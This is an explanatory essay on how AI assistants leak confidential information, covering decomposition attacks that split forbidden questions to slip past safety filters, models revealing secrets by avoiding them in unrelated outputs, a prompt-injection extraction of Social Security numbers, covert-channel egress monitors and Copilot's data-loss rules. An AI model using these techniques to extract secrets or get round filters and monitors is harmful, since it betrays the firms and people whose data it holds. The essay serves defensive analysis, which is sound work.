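In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how well the method works and distinguished two kinds of attacker. A security adversary wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output. An inferential adversary, such as the curious sales manager, wants to find something out and does not care whether any single output looks forbidden.

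Their measure uses multiple-choice questions. It compares how strongly the attacker believes in the correct answer before and after talking to the model:

leakage = belief after × log (belief after / belief before)

The logarithm alone is the same for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as for a rise from 10% to 90%, because both are ninefold. Multiplying it by the final belief makes the result a hundred times as large for the second rise.

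In the experiment, the attacker was a small open model and the target a much larger one, such as Llama 3.1 70B, with filters on both questions and answers. The researchers used 744 questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that safety filters flagged as dangerous. The attack went as follows:

1. The small model wrote up to three simpler questions whose answers would help with the forbidden one.
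2. The larger model answered each question that passed the filters, in a separate conversation, and the filters checked the answers.
3. The small model kept the relevant part of each answer.
4. It repeated this once with new questions, then answered the forbidden question itself.

PAIR, the jailbreaking method used for comparison, has the small model keep rewording the forbidden question until the larger one answers it. Splitting the question extracted more information on average than PAIR and set off the filters less often. In one case, the small model initially assigned a 10% probability to the correct answer and 84% to a wrong one. After three replies that passed every filter, it assigned 98.5% to the correct answer.

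The preprint, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), gives exact averages for a smaller set of 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions.

| Small model | Subject | Leakage: splitting | Leakage: PAIR | Filter alarms per attack: splitting | Filter alarms per attack: PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
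| | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

The difference in leakage is statistically significant in every row except the one for Mistral on chemistry questions. All these models are very old, so the direction of the results matters more than the size of the differences.

Splitting also failed in many cases. Sometimes the small model wrote a question about a computer program without including the program, or repeated the forbidden question. Some questions required a fact, such as a measured quantity, that nobody could have worked out from other facts.

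These experiments concern dangerous knowledge, which a model learns in training and which is the same for every user. Such knowledge is hard to remove, and splitting worked about as well on a version of Llama that the researchers had trained to forget it. A confidential memo is in the agent's context, and the firm can leave it out, so the leakage figures are weak evidence about an office assistant. But the point about isolated facts still applies to one. Norvale's price of $340 million is hard to infer because few other things in the office depend on it. The closing date is easier to infer because it affects calendars, travel and workloads.

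### A limit on leakage and what it costs

Glukhov and colleagues propose limiting how much an attacker can expect to learn, instead of judging whether each output is acceptable. The limit has to hold for any set of k questions and for every attacker whose prior beliefs fall within a specified range. If each answer leaks at most L, and the answers are independent once the secret is fixed, k answers leak at most k × L. Without that independence, the total can be higher.

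The preprint describes a simple way to enforce the limit. Software passes on the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns a blank, where

t = L / (largest expected leakage from any one answer)

Suppose the sales manager knows that the firm is buying one of ten competitors. An answer that identifies Norvale leaks 3.3 bits. If the firm will tolerate an expected leak of 0.33 bits over ten questions, each answer may leak 0.033 bits on average, so t is 1% and the assistant would return a blank 99 times out of 100, to honest users as well as curious ones.

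Even this would not protect the secret very well. The chance that at least one of ten answers gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, and one answer may be all the manager needs. Smith's objection to averages applies here, because the expected leak can be low even if the whole secret sometimes gets out. The firm would also need to know the most that any answer to any question could leak, which nobody can calculate for an office assistant.

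A cleverer mechanism might waste fewer answers, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that every mechanism of this kind makes the system less useful. Under a strict limit, honest users can learn a lot only about matters that the secret doesn't largely determine. The deal largely determines whether to hold a team trip in the middle of March, so a limit that hides the deal from a curious manager also prevents an honest manager from getting good advice about the trip.

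### A calendar, a refusal and a flight

Suppose the firm has told its assistant never to discuss acquisitions, and the filter still blocks Norvale's name, the price and the date. In the course of a week, the sales manager asks three questions:

- Could the directors meet a customer in the middle of March? The assistant replies that they have cleared their calendars that week.
- Is the firm planning to buy anyone? The assistant replies that it can't discuss that.
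- Is anyone else going to the airport on the 13th? The assistant replies that two of the firm's lawyers are flying to Denver.

Colleagues may normally see each other's calendars and bookings, and none of the replies contains a listed entry. But the manager knows that Norvale's head office is in Denver.

The table uses invented probabilities to show what the manager can conclude. At the start, the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that the firm is buying one of ten competitors, each equally likely, and so a 1% chance that it is buying Norvale. The first three columns of figures give the probability of each reply in three situations.

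| Reply | If buying Norvale | If buying another competitor | If no deal | Belief in any deal afterwards | Belief in Norvale afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendars cleared | 80% | 80% | 10% | 47% | 5% |
| Refusal | 90% | 90% | 30% | 73% | 7% |
| Flight to Denver | 50% | 2% | 2% | 90% | 66% |

The calculation multiplies each starting probability by the probabilities of the three replies, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. It assumes the replies are independent in each situation. The flight alone would have raised the manager's belief in Norvale to only 20%. Together, the three replies leak about 4 bits by the leakage formula with base-2 logarithms.

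Something similar happened in April 2019, when the oil company Occidental was bidding for its rival Anadarko. Flight data showed an Occidental jet in Omaha, where the investor Warren Buffett lives, on a Sunday. According to BloombergQuint's *Occidental Jet Flew to Omaha This Weekend, Flight Data Shows*, the research firm Gordon Haskett told clients on Monday that it couldn't say what the jet was doing there, but that Occidental might be asking Buffett for cash. The next day, Buffett's company announced a $10 billion investment (EnergyNow, 2019). Occidental's chief executive had flown in to ask for the money, according to Wieczner's *The Occidental-Anadarko Petroleum Merger’s Crude Truth About Oil Prices* (2019). One good guess doesn't show that such guesses are usually right, and a hedge fund analyst quoted by EnergyNow said that flight tracking had not been very useful before.

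Taking the memo out of the assistant's context would not solve this problem. Even if the assistant refused in the same way whether or not there was a deal, the calendars and the flight would still raise the manager's belief in Norvale to 55%. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale*, a study of database queries, notes that when only the sensitive data is withheld, it can still leak through other data that depend on it. The firm would also have to restrict the directors' calendars and the lawyers' bookings, even in ordinary weeks, because a restriction that appears only before a deal is another clue.

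### Remembering earlier answers

A filter could record what each user has learned and block the answer that would reveal the secret. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested this in 119 scenarios where several agents each held one harmless table. In one scenario, an attacker combined flight records, payments, personal details and approvals to find out which employee had flown to Honolulu on a company voucher. The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan each time, so the results are close to a worst case.

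All the agents in the comparison below knew which combinations were sensitive. Agents running on GPT-5 protected the secret in 75.9% of scenarios without a record of past questions and 92.1% with one. With the smaller model Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 35.8% to 29.8%, which could be chance. A record only helps if the model can work out what the earlier answers reveal together.

Pooling the agents' records and letting any agent veto an answer improved protection for two of the three models tested. The protection rate rose from 29.8% to 86.5% with Qwen and from 39.1% to 89.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but fell from 92.1% to 88% with GPT-5. Legitimate questions that needed several agents succeeded about as often as before, roughly two-thirds of the time. A stricter defence, in which each agent estimated what the attacker already knew, achieved a protection rate of up to 97%. But compared with no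 special defence, it reduced the success rate of legitimate questions from 69% to 57% with Qwen and from 66% to 53% with Gemini.

Refusing the last answer can reveal the secret. Suppose three employees earn $80,000 on average, and someone who knows this asks for the highest of the three salaries. The assistant checks the true figure and refuses only if answering would reveal somebody's exact salary. That happens only if the highest salary is also $80,000, which means all three earn $80,000, so the refusal reveals every salary. To avoid this, the assistant has to decide without checking the true figure, and refuse whenever any possible answer would reveal too much. It will then refuse many questions whose real answers are harmless.

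Records also fail when readers share what they learn. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that a defence based on a user's history has to trace all the questions to that user. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that when attackers can use accounts that the service can't connect, and can try again after a refusal, no such defence can reliably stop them while rarely blocking honest users. A firm has an advantage over a public chatbot because its employees log in under their own names, but it doesn't know what they tell each other. If one employee asks for the average salary of the ten lawyers and another asks for the average of nine of them, together they can work out the tenth lawyer's salary. It is safest to treat the whole staff as one reader, so that after anyone has asked for one average, nobody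 can have the other.

The record also doesn't include what a reader knows from elsewhere. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, mention newspapers, medical studies and labour statistics as possible sources. If a recruiter has told the employee that the new lawyer earns about a third more than her team's average, the employee can estimate her salary from one permitted answer giving that average. Rollings and Oard (2025), in *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk*, tested software that checks whether releasing one more item would help someone who knows the public facts infer a protected one. Existing techniques gave some protection, but a system that was good at making inferences was not necessarily good at preventing them.

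### Limiting questions and adding noise

A firm could instead limit how many questions each person may ask. *Bits Leaked per Query* gives a minimum for the number an attacker needs:

number of questions ≥ log₂ (1 / error rate) / (bits leaked per answer)

An attacker who wants to be wrong only 1% of the time needs at least 67 questions if each answer leaks 0.1 bits, but possibly only seven if each leaks one bit. A limit of 50 questions would therefore work against very small leaks. It would not have protected the lawyer's salary, which took two questions to uncover, or the Norvale deal, which took three. An assistant that answered only one question per employee would protect both, but few firms would pay for it.

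The other approach is to make the answers less accurate in a controlled way. Differential privacy, which grew out of Dinur and Nissim's work, adds random noise so that, as Microsoft's *Database Privacy* puts it, the system behaves "essentially" the same whether or not any one individual's data are included. One version of the definition compares two sets of data, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. For every possible output,

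P(output | D) ≤ e^ε × P(output | D′)

If ε is 0, the two probabilities are equal, which is noninterference for that person's record. If ε is 0.1, they differ by at most about 10%. The values of ε for successive answers add up, so the firm can set a limit on the total for each reader, or for all readers together, and stop answering when the total reaches it. This works better than a record of questions against readers who pool their answers, because the guarantee covers any combination of answers within the limit.

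The method suits statistics about large groups. If no salary is above $200,000, one person can change the average of 1,000 salaries by at most $200. The standard method for ε = 1 then adds noise with an average size of $200, which hardly matters. In the legal team of ten, one person can change the average by up to $20,000, so the noise must have an average size of $20,000. That protects the new lawyer from the subtraction but makes the team's average useless.

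Differential privacy limits only what someone can learn because her record is in the data, so it does not protect her from the employee who spoke to the recruiter. With an accurate enough average for a large group, that employee could estimate her salary even if her record were left out.

The Norvale deal is a single fact, so there is no large group to hide it in. Suppose the assistant gives the right advice about the middle of March with probability 75% and the wrong advice otherwise, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. An honest manager would get bad advice a quarter of the time, while a curious one could ask nine times and go with the majority, which would be right about 95% of the time. Storing the reply and repeating it whenever the same question came up wouldn't prevent this, because the manager could ask about a customer visit next, and then a training day. Many of an assistant's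 tasks also don't allow any noise. If it tells the lawyers the wrong time for their flight to Denver, they could miss it.

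## Secrets that show in answers about something else

The manager who deduced the Norvale deal asked about calendars and flights, which depended on the deal. A language model can also reveal a secret in an answer about an unrelated subject, because everything in its context affects every word it writes.

Suppose the firm tells its assistant to keep 14 March strictly private, and the assistant complies by never writing that date. The sales manager asks 40 times for a list of five random dates in March. If the assistant picks among the other 30 dates with equal probability, there is a 98% chance that 14 March will be the only date missing from all 40 lists. No list contains the secret, but noninterference fails, because without the deal 14 March would have come up as often as any other date.

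A keyword filter can make this worse. If it discards every list containing "14 March" and has the assistant try again, the date never appears in the lists, even when the assistant would have treated it like any other date.

Real models are less regular than this, and produce some numbers more often than others whether or not they have been given a secret. A missing number is therefore weak evidence of a secret until someone has studied how that particular model behaves.

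### A guessing game and a trained decoder

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, studied eight commercial models in this way. Their experiments take the form of a game:

1. A challenger puts a secret in the model's context.
2. The attacker sends requests that don't ask for the secret, and reads the replies.
3. The attacker guesses something about the secret, such as which of the ten digits is in a given position.

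Before the game, the attacker practises on the same public model, using made-up secrets and so knowing the right answers. This shows how likely each kind of reply is under each secret. In the real game, the attacker picks the secret s that makes all the replies r₁ to rₖ together most likely:

guess = the s that maximises P(r₁ | s) × P(r₂ | s) × … × P(rₖ | s)

One reply may reveal very little. But if each reply is 1.5 times as likely under the true secret as under a rival guess, 20 independent replies together are about 3,300 times as likely.

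The attacker sees only text and can't calculate these probabilities directly, so Fairoze and colleagues trained a small language model, which they call a decoder, to estimate them. In most tests they drew 1,000 random numbers as secrets, collected ten replies to each request for every secret, and held out a tenth of the secrets for testing. Decoders trained on shuffled answers did no better than chance, so the training procedure did not produce the results by itself.

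### What the decoder recovered

In the usual test of secrecy, the researchers asked for the secret directly 160 times, sometimes aggressively, and none of the eight models revealed it. They then made unrelated requests, many for random or invented numbers.

| Length of secret | Best results | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 digits | 100% recovered exactly from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
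| 4 digits | 82% recovered exactly from Claude Opus 4.6, 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | 41% of individual digits correct with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |

These results are best cases, because the researchers picked the request and decoder that worked best for each model and length. The decoder's training data also included every two-digit test secret, which is hard to avoid when only 100 exist, and a real attacker could train on all 100 too. At four digits, the training data included only five of the 98 test secrets, so the 82% recovery rate is more impressive. That rate depended on recovering the number one digit at a time and adapting each request to the digits already found; fixed requests recovered 44% of the secrets from the same model. With eight digits, the decoder always got the first digit of Gemini's secret right but did much worse on later ones.

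Requests for lists of numbers leaked the most, while requests for recipes, quizzes or creative paragraphs showed no detectable leakage of two-digit secrets.

Another test gave models a one-digit secret and 178 requests that real people had sent to a chatbot. The researchers deleted every digit from the replies, so the text could not contain the secret. A decoder that compared the overall content of the replies still identified Claude Opus 4.6's digit 61% of the time, against 10% by chance. For GPT-5.4, the best clue was the length of the replies, which identified the digit 41% of the time. One digit is only 3.3 bits, but these requests are closer to office work than the lists are.

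Fairoze and colleagues also tested personal facts, such as health conditions and financial events. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random selection of facts about a user, had it write routine messages, and asked a decoder which facts had been in the context. They also gave the messages to a language model that looked for each fact in the text, much as a semantic filter would. The advantage over chance is the share of present facts that a method detects minus the share of absent facts that it wrongly reports:

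- Decoder: 0.638 − 0.319 = 0.319
- Language-model judge: 0.082 − 0.024 = 0.058

From one email about changes in the user's productivity, the decoder detected that the context had included two books about adoption, which the email never mentioned. But it raised many false alarms. When the researchers made it as cautious as the judge, it found 14% of the facts that were present, compared with the judge's 8%. The test covered one user's profile, and the decoder reported only whether a known fact had been present.

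In a separate experiment, Fairoze and colleagues used prompt injection to steer personal-assistant agents and recovered complete Social Security numbers in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Avoiding a number gives it away

The researchers propose that these leaks come from suppression, meaning that a model avoids the value it has to protect. They measure it as

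suppression = 1 − (how often the model writes the secret / how often chance would produce it)

A score of 1 means the model never writes the secret, as with the assistant that never wrote 14 March, and a score of 0 means it writes the secret as often as expected by chance.

The best evidence comes from tests where the context held several numbers of the same length and only one was protected. In one such test, a decoder recovered Gemini 3.1 Pro's protected two-digit number 54% of the time and the others less than 1% of the time. If numbers leaked simply because they were in the context, the others should have leaked too.

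Models that suppressed their secret more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models. That figure mostly reflects the gap between the models that leak and those that hardly do. Claude Opus 4.6 suppressed its secret less than GPT-5.4 did but leaked more, so suppression doesn't fully explain the leaks.

Surprisingly, the decoder recovered more from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 when the secrecy instruction was a long, formal confidentiality policy than when it was a single line. The share of digits it got right rose from 5%, which is below chance, to 64% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 17% to 62% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording. Each of these figures comes from only ten test secrets, and the researchers trained the decoder on another instruction, so a decoder trained on the short one might have done better. The 160 direct requests were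 also too few to cover every wording, so it is unknown whether the short instruction would have stopped someone who simply asked for the secret.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to know how long the secret is, because the decoder produces a fixed number of digits. The instructions must also tell the model to protect that specific secret. A general request to be discreet gives the model no particular value to avoid, and the decoder recovered nothing when the instructions made only that request.

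The attacker must also know which model the agent uses and study it first. Studying Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $134 for a two-digit secret and about $5,000 for a four-digit one. The attacker does this on their own account, so the firm sees nothing unusual. One decoder then works against everyone who uses that model, so the cost is less of a deterrent than it seems. The attacker still needs replies from the agent that holds the secret, but an employee can already get them, and so can an outsider whose emails the agent answers.

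Two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, resisted when the secret had four or more digits. More practice data did not help, since their replies hardly depended on the secret. All eight models now have successors, and it isn't safe to assume that these leak less, because a model that has become better at refusing may avoid the secret more consistently.

### A secret word and a PIN

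Other researchers found similar leaks in 2026 with different methods. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, the source of the violin story, seven models each held one of 15 secret words and had to write short stories without hinting at it. Another model saw two stories and one word, and guessed which story's writer had held that word. It was right up to 79% of the time, against 50% by chance, although no story contained its writer's secret word.

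When told to avoid anything connected with the secret word, six of the seven models wrote stories so far from it that the reader chose correctly less than 50% of the time. With GPT-5.4 the reader was right only 9% of the time, so reversing its choices would have made it right 91% of the time. Under the same instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set at least ten of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but it set the story whose secret was "lighthouse" in a hospital.

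The stricter instruction did help against a reader with no list of candidates. Given 20 attempts, the guessing model named the exact word for 45 of 210 stories under the ordinary instruction and for two under the stricter one. This result does not cover a sales manager who has narrowed the target to ten competitors, because that manager already has a list.

*LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a four-digit PIN in its instructions. The researchers asked the model for lists of ten random even numbers. They had its weights (its parameters) and knew the instructions around the PIN, so they could insert a candidate PIN, calculate how likely the model was to produce the lists they had seen, and compare candidates without training a decoder.

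They discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit. From about 20 remaining lists for each PIN, they recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly, and another 12 were among their top five candidates out of 10,000. They did worse with other models, recovering one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo 2 7B.

| Study | Secret | What the reader had | Best result | Chance |
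|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairoze and colleagues | Four digits | Replies, and unlimited practice on the same model | 82% exact | 0.01% |
| *Can You Keep a Secret?* | One word | Two stories and the word | 79% correct choices | 50% |
| *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* | Four-digit PIN | About 20 lists, the model's weights and its instructions | 48% exact | 0.01% |

A fourth study, *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks*, reports success rates of up to 80% for attacks that use harmless questions and a weaker model as a stand-in for the target.

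Qwen tended to write its secret, while the commercial models avoided theirs. About 2% of Qwen's unfiltered lists contained the PIN, at least ten times the rate expected by chance. A reader can use either tendency to infer the secret, so a model is safe only if it writes the secret exactly as often as it would if it had never been given it.

This also makes it hard to choose a secrecy instruction. Forceful wording increased the leak of numbers from Claude Opus 4.6, but a warning that someone would check for leaks reduced it in Qwen. In a test where the reader chose among four PINs and a "no PIN" option, the warning cut correct choices from 79% to 44%, still more than double the 20% expected by chance. In the story experiment, when the secrecy instruction was left out, the reader chose correctly at least 97% of the time with four of the five models tested.

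Tasks that leave the model little choice are safer. Short jokes revealed nothing about the secret word because the models told the same few jokes whatever the word was. Qwen's lists revealed nothing when it could use only the numbers from 1 to 10, because the lists were nearly identical.

### Why filters have nothing to match

A pattern-based filter looks for the secret or something close to it, but here the secret's absence may be what reveals it. Adding more patterns to the filter doesn't help. The Qwen experiment removed copies and near-copies more thoroughly than most filters would, but nearly half of the PINs could still be identified from the remaining lists.

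A semantic filter has a similar problem, because a list of random numbers means nothing beyond the numbers in it and an email's length has no meaning. A filter that also reads the user's requests finds nothing suspicious in them, since nobody has asked the model to use a code. Stories are a partial exception, because a filter given the word "violin" could block the one about a stringed instrument, but it would have no basis for blocking a story that merely avoided music.

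Fairoze and colleagues claim that output filters are insufficient. The deleted digits and the weak language-model judge are good evidence for this, but the claim goes slightly beyond their tests, because they did not put a commercial filter between the model and the attacker.

A firm could train its own decoder and use it as a filter. This would work best when a single reply revealed a lot. When the evidence builds up over 20 replies, each reply is almost as likely under other secrets, and a filter strict enough to block them would also block much of the assistant's ordinary work. Which replies the filter blocked would also depend on the secret, so the blocks could become another clue.

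According to Fairoze and colleagues, a real defence would make a model's outputs nearly independent of the protected value. Training could push the model to produce every value of a short number equally often, but nobody knows how to list all the wording that would have to stay the same for a memo.

### Limiting how many bits can leave

If a firm can't recognise the replies that leak, it could instead limit the total amount of information that leaves. The idea goes back to Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). The confinement problem is how to let an untrusted program work on private data without letting it pass the data to the program's owner. Even if the program can't send messages, its owner has to receive a bill, and the program can hide information in the bill. Lampson thought restricting the bill's form could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits".

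To eliminate the leak, the customer would have to determine the bill's contents. That is reasonable for a bill, but a user who had to determine an assistant's replies in advance would not need the assistant. Lampson's less demanding suggestion was to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

A covert channel is a route for information that violates the system's security policy. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter in the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers, describes more than 100 bits per second as a high rate for such a channel and less than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. The table shows how long various secrets would take to leak at that limit and at a much stricter one.

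| Secret | Approximate size | At 1 bit per second | At 1 bit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a deal | 1 bit | 1 second | 1 hour |
| Four-digit PIN | 13 bits | 13 seconds | 13 hours |
| GitHub access key | 178 bits | 3 minutes | 7 days |
| 100,000 payment card numbers | 5 million bits | 58 days | 570 years |

A rate limit can therefore protect a customer database very well and a PIN hardly at all.

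*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) applies the idea to agents ("egress" means outgoing traffic). The monitor is part of a product from Metere's company, Enclawed, which also did the evaluation. An earlier paper, *enclawed* (Metere, 2026), presents the product as a hardened version of the personal assistant OpenClaw for regulated industries such as finance and healthcare.

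All outgoing text passes through one checkpoint. The software there removes or standardises variations that could carry hidden information, such as a choice between two words with the same meaning, and estimates how many hidden bits remain. It also controls when messages leave. If necessary, it releases them on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals nothing, although this makes users wait.

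For each destination, the monitor keeps a budget of hidden bits that refills at a steady rate. It charges every message its estimated number of bits, and when the budget runs out, it delays or cancels further suspicious messages. If the estimates are right, then

most hidden bits in time t = full budget + refill rate × t

A budget of 20 bits would let a four-digit PIN through at once, however slowly it refilled.

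Metere tested the monitor with 15 programs that each hid random bits in text, images or audio, and measured how much a matching decoder could still recover. With the default settings, the monitor reduced hidden information in text by 60.2% on average. Four of the hiding methods still worked perfectly, because by default the monitor only logs them. With every protection switched on, the reduction was 100%. The default settings are weaker to avoid disturbing legitimate messages when a firm first installs the product.

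The 100% applies only to methods that Metere chose and built, all of which hid information deliberately. None resembled a model that avoids a number without being asked. Metere's measurements left out an optional stage in which another language model rephrases each message. That stage might remove some of the differences in style that Fairoze and colleagues' decoder used. But rephrasing keeps the meaning, so it would still let through a list of dates that omits 14 March, or the assistant's discreet description of the takeover.

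The budget's protection depends on the estimates. Metere says that they are deliberately too high, but the software can't overestimate a leak it doesn't detect. If the monitor counted every message as leaking the most it could carry, about 1,560 bits for 100 tokens, a budget small enough to protect an access key would block almost all email. If it counts less, it has to pick out suspicious messages, and the messages in this section's experiments look ordinary.

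A limit that doesn't depend on such judgements has to restrict which messages the agent can send, for example to a menu of approved ones. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes software that forces each outgoing message into such a fixed set.

Metere concedes that no monitor can eliminate the leak, because an agent can always convey one bit by sending or withholding a message, and one bit is enough to tell the sales manager whether there is a deal.

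## Microsoft 365 Copilot: blocking documents instead of scanning answers

A firm that cannot stop an agent's answers from leaking a secret can try to keep the secret out of the agent's context. Microsoft's DLP rules for Microsoft 365 Copilot mostly take this approach. Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Microsoft's other office programs, answers questions using the firm's emails, chats and files. It had 15 million paid seats in February 2026, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

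Copilot works with its user's permissions, so according to Microsoft, it can show employees only items they can already access. This is safer than the setup in the Norvale example, where the assistant could read the memo while answering a sales manager who couldn't. If the firm has set the memo's permissions correctly, Copilot won't find it when the manager asks about a team trip. The DLP rules add a second layer of protection.

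### Rules for what goes in

An administrator can create three main kinds of rule for Copilot in Purview:

- A label rule names one or more sensitivity labels, such as "Highly Confidential". Copilot then doesn't read the contents of files and emails with those labels or use them in its answers. Microsoft introduced this rule in November 2024.
- A prompt rule lists types of sensitive information, such as passport or payment card numbers. If an employee types one into a request, Copilot refuses to answer and doesn't use the request for any search.
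- A web search rule uses the same kind of list but is less strict. Copilot still answers from the firm's internal data, but doesn't search the web.

The label rule doesn't depend on the memo's wording, because somebody has already decided that the file is sensitive and the software only has to read the label. The other two rules are pattern-based filters on the text the employee types. As Microsoft describes them, they wouldn't detect sensitive text that Copilot took from a file and put into a web search.

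A user can also confirm a guess through the prompt rule, as with the Norvale keyword list. Firms can define their own information types. If the security team added "Norvale", Copilot would refuse any request naming that company, with a message that the request contains sensitive information.

None of these rules examines what Copilot writes, and Microsoft does not appear to have added one that does. In July 2026, Microsoft introduced a single message for content that any DLP rule withholds from a Copilot user. Its notice listed protections for three kinds of input: prompts, emails from outside the firm, and material given to the model as a basis for its answer (grounding). The main additions to Copilot's DLP rules that Microsoft announced at its Ignite conference in November also check inputs, in this case retrieved material and attachments, according to Information security and compliance's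 *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (2026), a post on Albert Hoitingh's blog.

A firm can still use Purview's ordinary email rules to check Copilot-drafted messages when employees send them. This requires a separate policy, because a policy that covers Copilot can't cover any other location. But those rules rely on patterns too, so a paraphrase would still get through.

### What a label does for the Norvale memo

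Suppose the firm labels the memo "Highly Confidential" and sets a rule that stops Copilot from reading files with that label. A director then asks Copilot to write the sales team a note suggesting dates for spring events. The director has permission to open the memo, so without the rule Copilot could read it and advise the team to avoid the middle of March. With the rule, the memo's contents never reach the model and can't affect the note, however Copilot words it. This achieves noninterference for the contents of that file, which no filter on single answers can guarantee.

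But the rule applies no matter who is asking or what they need. The lawyers can't have Copilot summarise the memo for the board, even though everyone involved is allowed to read it. If they open the memo in Word, Copilot's functions there stop working. Two research designs are more selective. AirGapAgent chooses which data the agent gets for each task, and FIDES lets the agent read secrets but controls who receives its output.

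An excluded file can also reveal information through its title, because Copilot may still list the file in an answer's citations. A memo titled "Norvale purchase, closing 14 March" would give away the deal. An uninformative file name would prevent this, but Copilot's refusals are harder to fix. Office365ITPros tested the rule by asking Copilot about an invented "Project Bunny" mentioned in a labelled email. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the contents because of the email's sensitivity. That reply would suggest to anyone unsure that Project Bunny existed.

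Copilot shows these clues only to people who already have permission to open the file. The clues matter most when permissions are too broad or when someone forwards Copilot's answer.

Microsoft also protects content whose labels a firm chooses not to exclude. Since July 2026, files that Copilot creates receive the highest sensitivity label among their sources. Kusenberg (2026) demonstrated this in *Copilot Created the Document* with a fictional acquisition. Copilot turned a "Highly Confidential" conversation into a Word report, which received the same label although Kusenberg never set one.

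Label inheritance handles paraphrase better than a fingerprint does, because rewording a source doesn't change its label. A firm that excludes a label from Copilot also excludes any later file that inherits it. Inheritance can be too strict, since a harmless extract gets the same label as the secret parts of its source. It also gives no protection if the source has no label.

### The gaps that remain

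Microsoft's documentation describes several things the rules don't cover. Some of these changed during 2026, but in October *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) still listed titles, citations and uploads as leaks.

| Gap | Possible effect on the Norvale deal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Titles of excluded files | A citation shows "Norvale purchase" | Still a leak in October |
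| Files uploaded or linked in a prompt | Copilot uses a copy of the memo that a director uploads | Still unscanned; Microsoft has announced attachment scanning |
| Files and emails without a label | Copilot uses a lawyer's unlabelled notes | Microsoft has announced a check of their contents |
| Calendar invitations | Copilot uses "Norvale closing call, 14 March" | Unsupported in the April documentation |
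| Emails sent before 2025 | Copilot uses old correspondence about Norvale | Unsupported in the April documentation |
| Files stored outside SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage | Copilot uses a copy on a director's laptop | Microsoft has extended the label rule to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files stored anywhere |

The last change was possible because the software no longer looks up a label through the file's cloud address, which a file on a laptop doesn't have. According to Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, the office program now reads the label and passes it on.

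Missing labels are probably the most serious gap, because a deal produces many documents. If 12 files and emails mention the purchase, and each independently has a 95% chance of being labelled correctly, the chance that all 12 are is 0.95¹², or about 54%. One unlabelled email is enough to expose the deal to Copilot. IDM's *Copilot Gets Sensitive Data Guardrails in Purview* warned in April that firms without mature systems for classifying data may be only partly protected.

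A correctly labeled file can also be unprotected. Bertram warns that a file may be marked "Highly Confidential" while no Copilot rule refers to that label. Microsoft's default policy doesn't protect such files because it covers only what employees type. It also starts in simulation mode, so it logs sensitive prompts without blocking them until an administrator changes the setting.

### The planned check of unlabelled files

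On 3 December, Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) described a control for Cowork, Microsoft's agent for longer office tasks. The control would keep a file or email out of Cowork's answers if Purview had already classified its contents as sensitive, even if nobody had labelled it. Windows Forum gives January 2027 as the estimated date for the preview and general availability.

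Microsoft's September roadmap entry on DLP for Cowork covers only labelled sources, prompts and web searches, so it does not include this control. However, Microsoft has announced a similar check for Copilot, which looks for financial information or personal identity numbers in the material Copilot retrieves. According to Hoitingh's blog, most of the features announced at Ignite will enter public preview in January. So there is good evidence that Microsoft is building such checks, but less evidence that the one for Cowork will be generally available in January. The date could also slip, as Microsoft has already postponed general availability of its rule for emails from outside the firm to late January 2027.

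The new check would still rely largely on patterns, but it would apply them to documents before the agent can reword them. The Norvale memo contains the company's name, the price and the date in their usual forms, so a pattern that misses Copilot's summary might catch the original.

The new control would still miss a lawyer's email about "the Denver matter". Ordinary information types, such as card numbers, wouldn't match the memo either. The firm would have to define its own type for the deal, assuming the new control allows this as the prompt rule does. It would also have to remember to do this for each new secret, which is not much easier than remembering to label the files.

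### Labelled emails that Copilot summarised anyway

Customers first reported on 21 January 2026 that Copilot Chat was using emails labeled confidential despite rules that excluded them. Microsoft acknowledged the problem on 3 February in service advisory CW1226324, attributing it to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not seem to be affected. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February and expected to finish by 24 February.

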